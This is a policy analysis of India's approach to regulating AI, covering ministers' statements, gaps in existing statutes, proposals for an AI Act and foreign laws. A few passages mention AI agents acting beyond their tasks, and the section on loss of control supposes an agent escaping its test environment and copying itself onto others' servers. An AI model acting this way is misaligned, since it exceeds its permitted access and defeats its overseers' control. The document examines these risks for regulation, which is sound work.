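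Krishnan's "well-calibrated" rules allow for this, but the phrase doesn't specify which harm the rules should fit. If only a few models could cause a catastrophe, rules calibrated to that danger would be strict for those models and light for a start-up that helps farmers identify crop diseases. Rules calibrated to deepfakes would look very different. Calling a risk "real" also leaves unclear whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million.

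Krishnan's acceptance of the risk conflicts with two earlier official positions. The Guidelines based their rejection of a dedicated law on a risk assessment that did not include human extinction. If the government now agrees with him, it needs a new assessment, even if its conclusion about a law stays the same.

His position also conflicts with his advice in December to wait and learn from other countries' laws. Waiting makes sense for deepfakes, because a government can correct its rules after seeing the damage, but it is a poor way to deal with the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the rules.

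The case against a pause is also in tension with the case for domestic capacity. Krishnan set a high standard for Indian models in an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, *For Any Indian Foundational AI Model to Succeed, It Must Compete Globally*. A general-purpose model that competes with the best in the world is close to being a frontier model. If India's policy succeeds, its officials can no longer say that the dangerous work happens elsewhere. The government could attach safety conditions to public support more easily now, while the companies are small and need the processors, than after one of them has caught up.

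### What he proposed to do

Business Today's summary links only one step to his warning, the governance group under consideration. A coordinating group may be useful, but it is a modest response to a danger he accepts could be existential.

Three days later, officials at his ministry said that companies already had to report cyber incidents, including recent cases of AI agents acting beyond their intended tasks. They were tightening the norms, deadlines and required content of the reports. The law requires these reports, whereas the incident database in the Guidelines is voluntary. The reports would help the government learn about failures, but only after they had happened.

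The consultation paper that Vaishnaw promised in early October was to be the foundation of a techno-legal framework for AI, according to Hindustan Times. Krishnan's next launch, on 31 October, was a capacity-building handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). The handbook takes up the Guidelines' idea of extending India's consent-based data sharing to AI training.

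MeitY attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported. Krishnan had said in July that a law must keep pace with the technology and that designing one would take time. But advanced models will keep developing, so the ministry could give the same reason for delay in almost any month. A consultation paper is not binding, so MeitY could publish its options now and revise them as the models change.

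## The case for relying on existing laws, and the gaps in them

Until the middle of 2026, the government's usual answer to calls for an AI law was that India's existing laws were enough. It had wavered before settling on this. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the ministry startled the industry with an advisory that told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. It dropped this demand two weeks later. The Guidelines of November 2025 then made reliance on existing law the official policy.

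### Why existing laws might be enough

Supporters argue that a harm is illegal whatever tool causes it. Someone who clones a woman's voice to trick her father out of his savings has committed fraud, just as if he had imitated her himself. In an annex to *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the drafting committee matched seven harms, from impersonation to biased hiring tools, with laws that already apply to them.

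Supporters of relying on existing laws also argue that sector regulators know their fields. The Indian Council of Medical Research, for example, has guidelines on medical AI that call for bias audits, independent ethics review and a clear division of responsibility between developers and health-care providers. A general AI regulator would have to learn a lot about medicine to write such guidelines. But the council's document is ethical guidance, and the telecom standards body's test for fairness in AI is voluntary, so expert bodies do not always have the power to compel compliance.

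A statute written now could also age quickly, as the IT Act has. Parliament passed it in 2000 with a definition of "intermediary" broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, and the committee thought it unclear how that definition applies to a system that writes its own content. This is a good reason to doubt that legislators in 2026 can anticipate the AI of 2036, but also to doubt that India can keep relying on the IT Act.

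Ministries can change rules much faster than Parliament can change Acts. The February 2026 rules on synthetic media cited the new criminal procedure code in places where they also needed to cite the penal code. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) fixed the references 16 days later. Officials can sometimes act without a new rule or statute. Kumar reported in July that, after videos spread of e-rickshaws being disabled remotely through a battery app, the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores. This remedy depended on the two companies agreeing to help.

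Some supporters of the government's approach argue for lighter duties on developers, a case that would hold even if existing laws had large gaps. Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of the Guidelines, told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" and gives developers more freedom than the European Union's AI Act. Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India, praised the country for regulating without stifling innovation and investment, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026).

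Nasscom, the software industry's main trade body, publishes a responsible AI playbook for developers, which is one of the voluntary frameworks the committee listed. In a June statement, as reported in IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), it called for governance that is "workable on the ground" but took no position on a statute.

Krishnan came closest to claiming that existing law was sufficient, but even he implied that it needed strengthening. In November 2025 he said the government would consult widely and strengthen existing law instead of writing prescriptive regulation, according to the law firm AZB & Partners on Mondaq.

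On 23 October 2026, Vaishnaw gave up the view that existing laws are enough, saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not say what had prompted the change, so that view is best checked one harm at a time.

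### Seven harms under current law

The table lists the main provisions for each harm and the maximum penalties. The BNS is the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the penal code in force since July 2024. The DPDP Act is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and CERT-In is the government's cyber-incident response team.

| Harm | Main provisions | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
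| Impersonation fraud | IT Act, section 66D; BNS, sections 318 and 319 | The fraudster | Three years and ₹100,000 under the IT Act; seven years and a fine under the BNS if the victim hands over property | Duties on makers of voice-cloning tools; more investigators |
| Cyberattack | IT Act, sections 66 and 66F; CERT-In's 2022 directions | The attacker; an organisation that fails to report an incident | Three years or ₹500,000, or both; life for cyberterrorism; one year or ₹10 million, or both, for disobeying CERT-In | A duty to test models for hacking ability before release |
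| Deepfakes | IT Rules as amended in 2026; IT Act, section 67A | The creator; a platform that ignores the rules | Five years and ₹1 million for a first offence with sexually explicit material; loss of legal immunity for the platform | Clear coverage of companies whose models make the content |
| Misuse of personal data | DPDP Act and its 2025 rules | The company that decides why and how to use the data | ₹2.5 billion for poor security; ₹500 million for most other breaches | Main duties before May 2027; compensation for victims |
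| Discriminatory automated decision | Laws on disability, gender identity, caste and wages | Usually the employer | Often small, such as ₹20,000 for a first case of sex discrimination in hiring | A general ban on discrimination by private firms; a right to an explanation |
| Election manipulation | BNS, sections 174 and 175; Representation of the People Act 1951, section 123 | Whoever interferes with voters or publishes the falsehood; the candidate | One year for undue influence; a fine for lies about a candidate's character; loss of the seat | A rule on covert, tailored persuasion |
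| Loss of control of an advanced model | None specific; BNS, section 106, if negligence causes a death | Unclear | Five years for causing death by negligence | Duties to test, contain and be able to shut down the model |

The committee's annex of harms has no row for cyberattacks, election manipulation or loss of control, three dangers that Sitharaman and Krishnan stressed in September 2026. The committee does discuss cyber-incident reporting elsewhere.

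Current law works best when a person uses AI to commit an ordinary crime. It works much less well when nobody intended harm, because most of these offences require dishonesty, fraud or knowledge that something is false.

### Laws that India does not enforce, or has not yet brought into force

Impersonation fraud is already illegal, and the IT Act applies to offenders abroad if they use a computer located in India. The difficulty is catching offenders. Section 78 of the Act allows only officers ranked inspector or above to investigate its offences, which rules out most of the police force.

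A new AI law would do little for the father in the example above, because a second statute against fraud would not help the police find the fraudster. The rules on synthetic media do not help much either, because a criminal who plays a cloned voice over the phone never uploads it to a platform that could label it.

Cyber rules have a similar problem. CERT-In's directions, issued in April 2022, require organisations to report incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep system logs for 180 days. They also require providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and identity, to keep customer records. Krishnan acknowledged in July that many VPN providers serve Indian customers from abroad without registering in India. He said the answer would have to be partly technical and partly legal.

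The weakest part of the government's old case was data protection. When it cited the DPDP Act to the Rajya Sabha in December 2025, the Act's main duties were still 17 months from taking effect. The rules of November 2025 set three dates:

- In November 2025, the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board began to apply.
- In November 2026, registration opened for consent managers, companies that handle people's permissions for them.
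- In May 2027, the duties on consent, security, breach notices, correction and erasure begin, along with the power to fine companies for breaking them.

Until May 2027, people have to rely mainly on section 43A of the IT Act, which entitles them to compensation if a company's negligent security for sensitive data causes them a loss. The DPDP Act will repeal this section when its main duties take effect, and fines under the new Act go to the government. A patient whose medical records leak in 2028 will be able to complain to the Board, which may fine the hospital a very large sum but cannot give any of it to the patient.

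### Where the law stops short of the developer

The 2026 amendments to the IT Rules are India's most detailed AI rules. They don't cover AI-generated text, as the law firm Freshfields points out, although the older rules on unlawful content still apply to it. Prasada nevertheless included synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to Parliament in August. The amendments also exempt routine editing, accessibility features and good-faith educational work.

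Companies covered by the rules must label synthetic content prominently and embed metadata that helps trace it. They must not let anyone remove the labels, and they must use technical measures to block illegal material, according to the legal news site LatestLaws. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Every three months, platforms must remind users that breaking their terms can lead to suspension, Bar and Bench reported.

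The deadlines for dealing with unlawful content are now very short:

| Trigger | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a court or authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| General complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Prasada described the first two changes in a parliamentary answer (IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026)). *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports the third, along with worries that platforms will rely on automated removal and take down satire or political comment by mistake. That seems likely, since three hours is not long to decide whether a clip of a minister is a forgery or satire. The ministry also relaxed its draft requirement that labels cover 10% of the image, and the final rules only require them to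 be prominent. The Pioneer reported that the ministry has since proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video.

The main sanction for ignoring the rules is the loss of immunity under section 79 of the IT Act. This section protects an intermediary from liability for other people's unlawful content, as long as it does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. If a platform loses this protection, victims can sue it and prosecutors can charge it over what its users post, which is a serious threat to a company like Meta or Google.

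It is much less clear what the threat means for a company whose own model makes the content. The rules cover intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic media, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a notice from the data security body that Nasscom set up. But the committee thought section 79 immunity probably did not apply to many systems that generate or modify content.

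A start-up that runs an image generator has to label its images only if a court treats it as an intermediary. Otherwise the labelling duty doesn't apply, and the start-up has no immunity to lose. A victim could still try to hold it directly responsible for an image, but most of the relevant offences require intent or knowledge, and the start-up may never have seen the picture. The government acknowledged in its February explainer, also called *India AI Governance Guidelines*, that it was not clear enough how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

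The rules have even less effect on models that anyone can download. Someone who runs one on a laptop uses no intermediary until they upload the result, and by then they may have left out the label and removed the metadata.

The same gap exists for cyberattacks. The IT Act punishes the hacker, and CERT-In can punish a victim that fails to report the attack. But neither the Act nor CERT-In's directions require the developer to check before release whether its model can break into a bank, even though the developer is often best placed to do so.

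India's law against prenatal sex selection prohibits doctors from revealing the sex of a foetus and companies from selling ultrasound machines to unregistered clinics. The committee wanted the Act reviewed because AI models that analyse scans could also reveal the sex. A downloadable model is much harder to control than an ultrasound machine, but the Act is a precedent for placing duties on those who make and sell a dangerous tool as well as those who use it.

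Two general statutes apply to developers in some circumstances. The DPDP Act will bind a developer that decides to train a model on personal data, including a foreign developer that offers services to people in India. However, the Act does not apply to data that people have made public themselves, so a developer may be free to train on their public posts. The committee considered the scope of this exemption unsettled.

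The Consumer Protection Act 2019 covers false claims about AI products. The Central Consumer Protection Authority can order corrective advertising and fine a company up to ₹1 million for a misleading advertisement, or ₹5 million for a repeat offence, but these sums are trivial for a frontier developer. The Act also makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines products as physical goods, and it is doubtful whether a model counts. The Act excludes services provided free of charge, which on a plain reading leaves out the free versions of most chatbots.

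### Harms that no rule covers

Indian law bans only some discrimination by private companies. The Constitution's guarantees of equality mostly bind the state. Three statutes protect people with disabilities, transgender people, and members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and the Code on Wages bans sex discrimination in hiring. The committee cited all four statutes as answers to biased recruitment tools. But a private firm that uses a model that marks down job applicants with Muslim surnames may break none of these laws.

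Even where a ban exists, the applicant has to find out about the bias. No general Indian law gives her a right to know that a model rejected her, to get an explanation or to have a person review the decision. From May 2027, the DPDP Act will require companies to keep the personal data they use for such decisions accurate and complete, but a model can still discriminate using accurate data. The 2025 rules will also require the largest data-holding companies, once the government designates them, to check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights. This duty is promising, but it may well not cover a hospital chain or recruitment agency.

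Election law mainly prohibits bribery, intimidation and lies. Section 175 of the BNS punishes a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct, and a candidate who wins with the help of such lies can lose the seat. The Election Commission has also told parties to label synthetic campaign material. These rules do not clearly cover the tailored persuasion that worried Sitharaman. For example, a campaign could send a nervous pensioner accurate reports of local burglaries every day for a month.

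The BNS does have a broader offence of "undue influence", which includes interfering with the free exercise of an electoral right. A bold prosecutor might try to use it, but a court would struggle to separate this kind of persuasion from ordinary campaigning. Consent rules for personal data may help more, because after May 2027 a party will generally need voters' permission to profile them individually, unless it uses only data they have made public.

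Existing law barely covers loss of control over AI. For example, an advanced agent that a company is testing might escape its test environment and copy itself onto someone else's servers. Section 66 of the IT Act requires dishonest or fraudulent intent, which the company would not have had, and a court cannot imprison a model. The servers' owner could claim compensation under section 43 for unauthorised access, but would have to persuade an adjudicator that the company was the "person" who gained access. If someone died, prosecutors could consider a negligence charge.

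All of these remedies come after the damage. No Indian statute specifically requires the company to test the agent for this behaviour, to contain it properly or to be able to shut it down. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the government block public access to an online service on grounds such as national security and public order. The government might use this power against a dangerous chatbot, but blocking a website does not delete a copy of the model already running elsewhere.

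### What only Parliament can change

The government can do much to improve enforcement without Parliament. It can train more investigators, give the Data Protection Board enough staff, and bring forward the start dates for the data protection duties, which it set itself.

Section 70B of the IT Act gives CERT-In an underused power to demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, companies and "any other person". CERT-In could probably use it to require AI developers to report when a model attacks a computer system or gets around its security controls, with the same penalties as for other cyber incidents. The power covers only cybersecurity, so CERT-In could not use it to impose a general duty to test models for bias or for the ability to help make weapons.

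Rules under the IT Act have narrower limits. According to a note published by the legal directory Chambers, MeitY based the synthetic-media rules on section 87 of the Act. The two clauses it relied on concern blocking content and the duties of intermediaries, and neither mentions developers. A ministry that makes rules that exceed the Act also risks losing in court. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit label online news about the government as false, partly because the amendment went beyond the Act.

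MeitY may still try to make fuller use of these powers. In August an official said the ministry might notify a rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The rule would give this guidance nearly the force of law for platforms, without a vote in Parliament. It would not affect companies that are not intermediaries, and it could face the same kind of legal challenge as the 2023 amendment.

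Parliament would have to legislate to impose general safety duties on developers, settle how they share liability with the companies and people who use their models, or create substantial new penalties. It would also have to legislate to ban discrimination by private companies generally, let junior police officers investigate offences under the IT Act, or let victims receive compensation under the DPDP Act.

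Parliament could fill these gaps without a dedicated AI law. The committee recommended amending the IT Act to define developers, deployers and users and set out their obligations, and Parliament could address compensation and discrimination in other Acts. Such amendments would probably be enough for deepfakes and personal data. They would suit loss of control over AI systems less well, because the IT Act mainly regulates people who misuse computers and companies that carry online content.

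## The case for a dedicated law, and the government's move towards it

Parliament could close many of the gaps in Indian law by amending existing Acts. Advocates of a dedicated AI law therefore need to show both that India should impose new duties and that these duties belong in a single statute.

*AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026), a June article in the trade publication exchange4media, briefly makes the case for a dedicated law. It argues that the data protection Act covers privacy but does not regulate AI systems, so it is unclear who is accountable for a model and what happens when it is biased or hurts someone.

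Bharti Pardhi of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill in December 2025. It would set up a statutory ethics committee and allow fines of up to ₹50 million. But Pardhi is not a minister, and Parliament has not passed a bill introduced by a non-minister since 1970. Columnists in two national newspapers pressed for stronger measures in August and September 2026. By October the most powerful advocate of a law was Vaishnaw, who has said much more about when India needs one than about why.

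### What guidelines cannot do

Voluntary guidelines work worst when being careful loses a company business. Suppose two start-ups sell AI agents to hospitals. One finds in testing that its agent occasionally changes a prescription, so it delays the launch by three months and reports the problem. The other does not test, launches on time and wins the contracts. A legal duty to test would remove most of the second firm's advantage, because it would have to test too.

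The RBI has shown how quickly a regulator can act when it can compel firms to respond. In early June 2026, it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the technology company Persistent Systems, noted in a July column for IAPP that the firms' boards had to approve the assessments. Outside finance, CERT-In's powers cover only cybersecurity, and no authority clearly has the power to ask every recruiter in India whether its software discriminates, or every developer what its latest model did in testing.

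The threat of lawsuits can't fill this gap for the worst harms. A start-up whose agent causes billions of dollars of damage will go bankrupt long before it compensates everyone, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

The Guidelines committee had reason to fear that penalties would lead companies to hide incidents. To avoid this, an Act could require companies to report incidents, bar regulators from using a prompt report as grounds for a fine, and punish only concealment.

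A harder objection is that India already fails to enforce many of its laws. A law requiring tests would achieve little if nobody competent read the results. Still, a duty on developers should be easier to enforce than the law against voice-cloning fraud, because widely used models come from a few identifiable developers with offices and customers. The duty would be harder to enforce against foreign companies and people who modify downloaded models.

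### One law or several amendments?

A developer may sell the same model to a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency. The RBI can require the bank to check it. Under medical ethics guidance, the hospital should check it too, but the guidance is not binding. The recruitment agency may receive no instruction or guidance at all. If the model has a flaw, each customer sees only a small part of the evidence, and the hospital and the agency may not look for it.

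The best argument for a law that applies across sectors is that a duty on the developer would protect all three customers, and one thorough test would probably cost less than three partial ones. Sector regulators would still have plenty to do, because a model that is safe for writing job advertisements may be dangerous in a clinic.

The argument about victims is also fairly good. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, complained of deepfakes. The next day, the Madras High Court told police to promptly investigate the circulation of doctored images of a woman living in Singapore. Nadkarni describes both cases. Existing law offered a remedy in both, but the victims had to go to a high court to get it, which few people can afford.

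Someone with a less obvious injury may not know where to complain. A complaint about a loan goes to the bank and then to the RBI's ombudsman, one about a deepfake goes to the platform or the police, and one about a faulty product goes to a consumer commission. A single office could at least forward complaints to the right body and notice when many involve the same model. The government could open such an office without Parliament, but it would need an Act to let the office order compensation.

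Judges can sometimes deal with new problems themselves. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company-law tribunals that had relied on precedents invented by AI. It then told the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to set up a committee on disciplining advocates who cite fake cases. But judges can act only when someone brings a case, and they cannot run a testing programme.

Advocates also argue that a dedicated law would give companies certainty. The government's record partly supports them, since its changes of course had caused some confusion by 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. MeitY can still act abruptly. Shortly after WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 of the IT Act. It also asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch until the ministry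 finished consulting. The feature did not involve AI, but an AI company that relies on section 79 for immunity could receive a similar demand.

But this is the weakest of the arguments, because a statute provides certainty only if it contains the details. After Parliament passed the data protection Act, companies waited 27 months for the rules that told them how to comply. An AI Act that left its main definitions to the ministry would have the same problem. The supposed beneficiaries haven't pushed hard for a law either, and Nasscom took no position on one in June.

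There is a strong case for new legal duties but a weaker one for putting them in a separate Act, because an amended IT Act could also place duties on developers and create a complaints office. Nadkarni suggested in July that the government might make AI part of its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. That would be reasonable if the overhaul were close, but MeitY published its blueprint for a replacement in 2023 and has not yet introduced a bill. A separate Act could move ahead without waiting for agreement on the other outdated parts of India's internet law.

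### How Vaishnaw came to support a law

Vaishnaw's position has changed less than the headlines suggest. In December 2024, he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it would need a "lot of consensus", according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*.

NDTV (2025) reported that at its annual summit in October 2025, he said AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and also needed a technical solution. He was announcing regulations on deepfakes, which he said would come "very soon". They took effect four months later.

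By 10 June 2026 he had told a news agency that "there is a requirement for a new law" and that the government was discussing one with industry, exchange4media reported. Nadkarni thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. But in December the government had told Parliament only that a law was unnecessary "at this stage", which left open the possibility of one later.

The minister went further on 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. He said it was time for India to have a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. He also repeated that law alone could not regulate AI. Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) quotes him as saying the consultation paper "will form the basis for the regulations on AI". In India "regulations"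 can mean rules that a ministry makes under an existing Act, so he did not clearly commit to a new statute.

He removed most of that ambiguity on 23 October at the next NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, where he said AI's risks had crossed a threshold and now warranted both a law and more regulation. EconoTimes reported that he wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and that he called for shared international principles for evaluating AI.

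He did not say what the threshold was. Better labels and faster takedowns might be the answer if he meant that deepfakes had become too convincing, but India would need to place duties on developers if he meant that the models themselves had become dangerous. He said banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance were adopting AI rapidly, but he set out no obligations for any of them. Banking, finance and insurance already have some of India's most active regulators.

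Vaishnaw now considers a law necessary but insufficient. He still uses his October 2025 line about not regulating "simply by passing a law". The main change is that he no longer treats the limits of legislation as a reason to do without it.

### The promised consultation paper

The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the paper should cover. Vaishnaw said the most important point was "safety-related to AI use". He called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society, and said people were finding them harder to recognise. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society is left behind.

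He added psychological harm, which is not one of the Guidelines' six categories of risk. He may have been thinking of people who become dependent on chatbots or whose delusions a chatbot reinforces. Skills and inclusion are important, but they are mainly matters for training budgets. A paper that covered them alongside cybersecurity and deepfakes could easily contain little about any one duty.

Press accounts of the speech do not mention loss of control over advanced models, although Krishnan had acknowledged the existential risk three weeks earlier. The phrase "AI use" also follows the Guidelines' focus on applications. A paper could cover the minister's whole list without addressing whether developers should test frontier models before release.

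Vaishnaw said, "The industry has to take the primary responsibility." This could mean the law would place duties on companies, as the February rules do by requiring platforms to label synthetic media. It could also mean companies would regulate themselves, roughly as the Guidelines already provide. The two readings lead to very different laws, and the choice between them may be the most important one to be made in the paper.

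In the same speech, he announced a panel of approved firms and start-ups that could bid to supply AI to government departments. The panel would let the government set safety conditions in its contracts without a new law, but only for firms that want its business.

The timetable was ambitious. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that he would ask the department to produce the paper, which suggests that MeitY had done little work on it. On 23 October he promised it in the "coming weeks" but gave no date. The one-month timetable ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported the delay, which MeitY attributed to developments in advanced AI models. The delay came amid international concern about AI and encryption.

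If the ministry's explanation is sincere, it may be good news for people who thought the October list too narrow. Progress in frontier models would be a poor reason to delay a paper about only deepfakes and skills, but a decent one if officials have decided that it must cover those models too. The ministry may instead have missed an unrealistic deadline.

Other AI papers have been delayed much longer. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months. The committee had still not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

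As of 6 December 2026, the government had promised a paper and its IT minister had said that India needed a law, but the government had published neither the paper nor a draft bill.

### From a consultation paper to an Act in force

A consultation paper does not oblige the government to legislate. If it does go ahead, a bill would normally pass through these steps:

1. MeitY collects comments on the paper and drafts a bill with the law ministry. A 2014 government policy asks ministries to publish draft bills for at least 30 days, but they often don't.
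2. Other ministries comment, and the Cabinet approves the bill.
3. A minister introduces it in either house of Parliament. The house may send it to a committee, which can take months or years.
4. Both houses pass the bill and the President assents, which makes it an Act.
5. The government chooses when each part takes effect, unless the Act sets the dates itself.
6. The ministry writes the detailed rules and sets up any new regulator.

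The data protection law shows how long this can take. In November 2017, a committee chaired by B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, published a paper for public comment. That paper is the closest equivalent to the one MeitY is now due to publish.

| Stage of the data protection law | Date | Time since the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| First draft bill | July 2018 | 8 months |
| Government introduces a bill | December 2019 | 2 years 1 month |
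| Government withdraws it | August 2022 | 4 years 9 months |
| New draft bill | November 2022 | 5 years |
| Parliament passes the Act | August 2023 | 5 years 9 months |
| Final rules | November 2025 | 8 years |
| Main duties take effect | May 2027 | 9 years 6 months |

If MeitY published its AI paper in January 2027 and each later step took as long as it did for the data protection law, India would have an AI Act in October 2032, and companies would have to obey its main provisions from July 2036.

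That is probably too pessimistic. A joint committee of Parliament spent two years on the first data protection bill and proposed 81 amendments. Vaishnaw, already IT minister, then withdrew it and started again. The second bill went from draft to Act in under nine months, including only about a week in Parliament. The government had also been arguing about limits on its own access to people's data, whereas an AI law could be aimed mainly at companies.

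Vaishnaw has also shown that he can move much faster. In August 2025 he introduced a bill to ban online games played for money, and both houses passed it within two days. But MeitY had not published a draft for comment, and gaming companies soon challenged the law in court. An AI bill rushed through the same way would be more likely to contain definitions that cover the wrong companies or leave out some that it should regulate.

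On a plausible fast schedule, the paper would come out in January, a published draft would follow in the spring, and a bill would reach Parliament in the monsoon session, which usually starts in July. The government has a reason not to delay long after that, because a general election is due by 2029 and a bill pending in the Lok Sabha lapses when the house dissolves.

Passing an AI Act quickly would not make its duties apply quickly. Almost four years will have passed between Parliament's approval of the data protection Act and the start of its main duties, because that Act let the government choose the dates. Parliament could avoid a similar delay by writing the start dates into an AI Act, with early dates for duties that need few detailed rules, such as reporting serious incidents.

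## What an Indian AI Act could contain

The government has not published a design for an AI Act, and officials have hinted at different scopes for one. In April an official told Aryan that any firm that builds or sells AI tools in India should be accountable for them and obey Indian law. The framework then under discussion would have covered developers of small language models as well as large ones. By July, according to Prokerala, policymakers were working on the risks of frontier models and wanted to leave start-ups and research institutions flexibility. The law's contents would depend heavily on whether it covered every company that sells a chatbot or only a handful of frontier developers.

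In March, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, along with age restrictions for certain platforms. It also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, the planned replacement for the IT Act. The Home Ministry had said the new act would also deal with AI. The committee did not explain how the two laws would relate to each other.

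The more developed proposals come from outside the government:

- Bharti Pardhi's private member's Bill of December 2025 centres on a statutory ethics committee. SCC Online's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025* summarises its clauses.
- Sen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy*, proposes voluntary codes for lesser harms and binding duties for "high-impact" systems.
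- Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, wants India to study the laws of the European Union and South Korea, and to require approval before anyone uses AI in health or finance.
- Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, ask for independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on access to them.
- Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants a law with EU-style risk tiers that binds the state as strictly as business.

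A narrower private member's bill, on employees' rights, came up for introduction in the upper house in February 2025, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Private Members' Bills* (2025).

### The foreign laws behind the proposals

Pattanaik and Tiwari draw on the EU's AI Act. Sen lists South Korea's AI Basic Act as a reference and closely follows its definition of a high-impact system. None of the five proposals is modelled on the American state laws on frontier models, but the framework officials described in July has much in common with California's. It would focus on frontier risks and spare start-ups.

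| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Bans from February 2025; general-purpose models from August 2025; most high-risk uses from December 2027; AI in regulated products from August 2028 | January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | January 2026 |
| Uses covered | A few banned; strict duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | Duties for high-impact uses such as loan decisions | None |
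| Models covered | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | The most powerful models | The most powerful models |
| Training compute that marks a powerful model | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | 10²⁶ operations |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 | $1 million per violation |

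The EU set its current dates for high-risk uses through amendments in 2026. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how companies could comply were not ready. Pattanaik wants India to learn from Europe's stumbles, and the most useful lesson is probably to write the standards before setting the date.

New York's governor signed a law similar to California's in December 2025. President Trump issued an order on screening frontier models before release. In *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Bhutia described the order in June as part of a wider change in attitude among governments.

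Some Indians want to borrow little from other countries' AI rules. According to Prokerala, the government has said it will replicate neither the EU's Act nor the light approach the United States took at first. In October, experts interviewed by the Press Trust of India wanted India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other risks, and opposed copying a US safety pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

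### Uses, models or companies

A drafter has to decide what triggers the law's duties. The Guidelines would govern uses, and most of the Indian proposals do the same. Pardhi's Bill, according to the Lok Sabha's *The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025*, covers AI in decision-making, surveillance and algorithmic systems. A rule about uses imposes duties where people get hurt. It also stays relevant as models change, because refusing someone a loan will still matter in 2036.

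The weakness of this approach is that a general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer releases it. Ravindran and Joshi blame rogue behaviour by AI agents on unchecked training runs. If they are right, a law that applies only once a bank or hospital starts using a model comes too late. The argument is striking because Ravindran chaired the Guidelines committee, which had chosen less than a year earlier not to regulate the underlying technology.

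A June legal paper on SCC Online (2026) gives another reason to regulate models, which is that India's existing Acts assume conventional software, whose behaviour depends on how someone coded it. The paper criticises the Guidelines for barely explaining why laws written for such software should suit AI, which is materially different.

The usual way to single out dangerous models is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train them. A company can estimate this figure before training starts, and small firms never come near the threshold. But the measure is crude because better methods produce stronger models from the same computation, so a threshold that covers the right models in 2027 may miss dangerous ones in 2029. Testing what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank's computer systems, would be more accurate, but the results come only after training and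 the tests require competent people to run them.

The choice of threshold could affect whether an Indian law covers Indian models. The Standing Committee's report describes a planned government-controlled cluster of 3,000 next-generation AI chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days and California's 10²⁶ in almost 13 months. A law using the European threshold could easily cover a model trained on the government's own machines, while one using California's would probably cover only foreign models for some time. That would be politically convenient but would do nothing about the risks of a strong Indian model.

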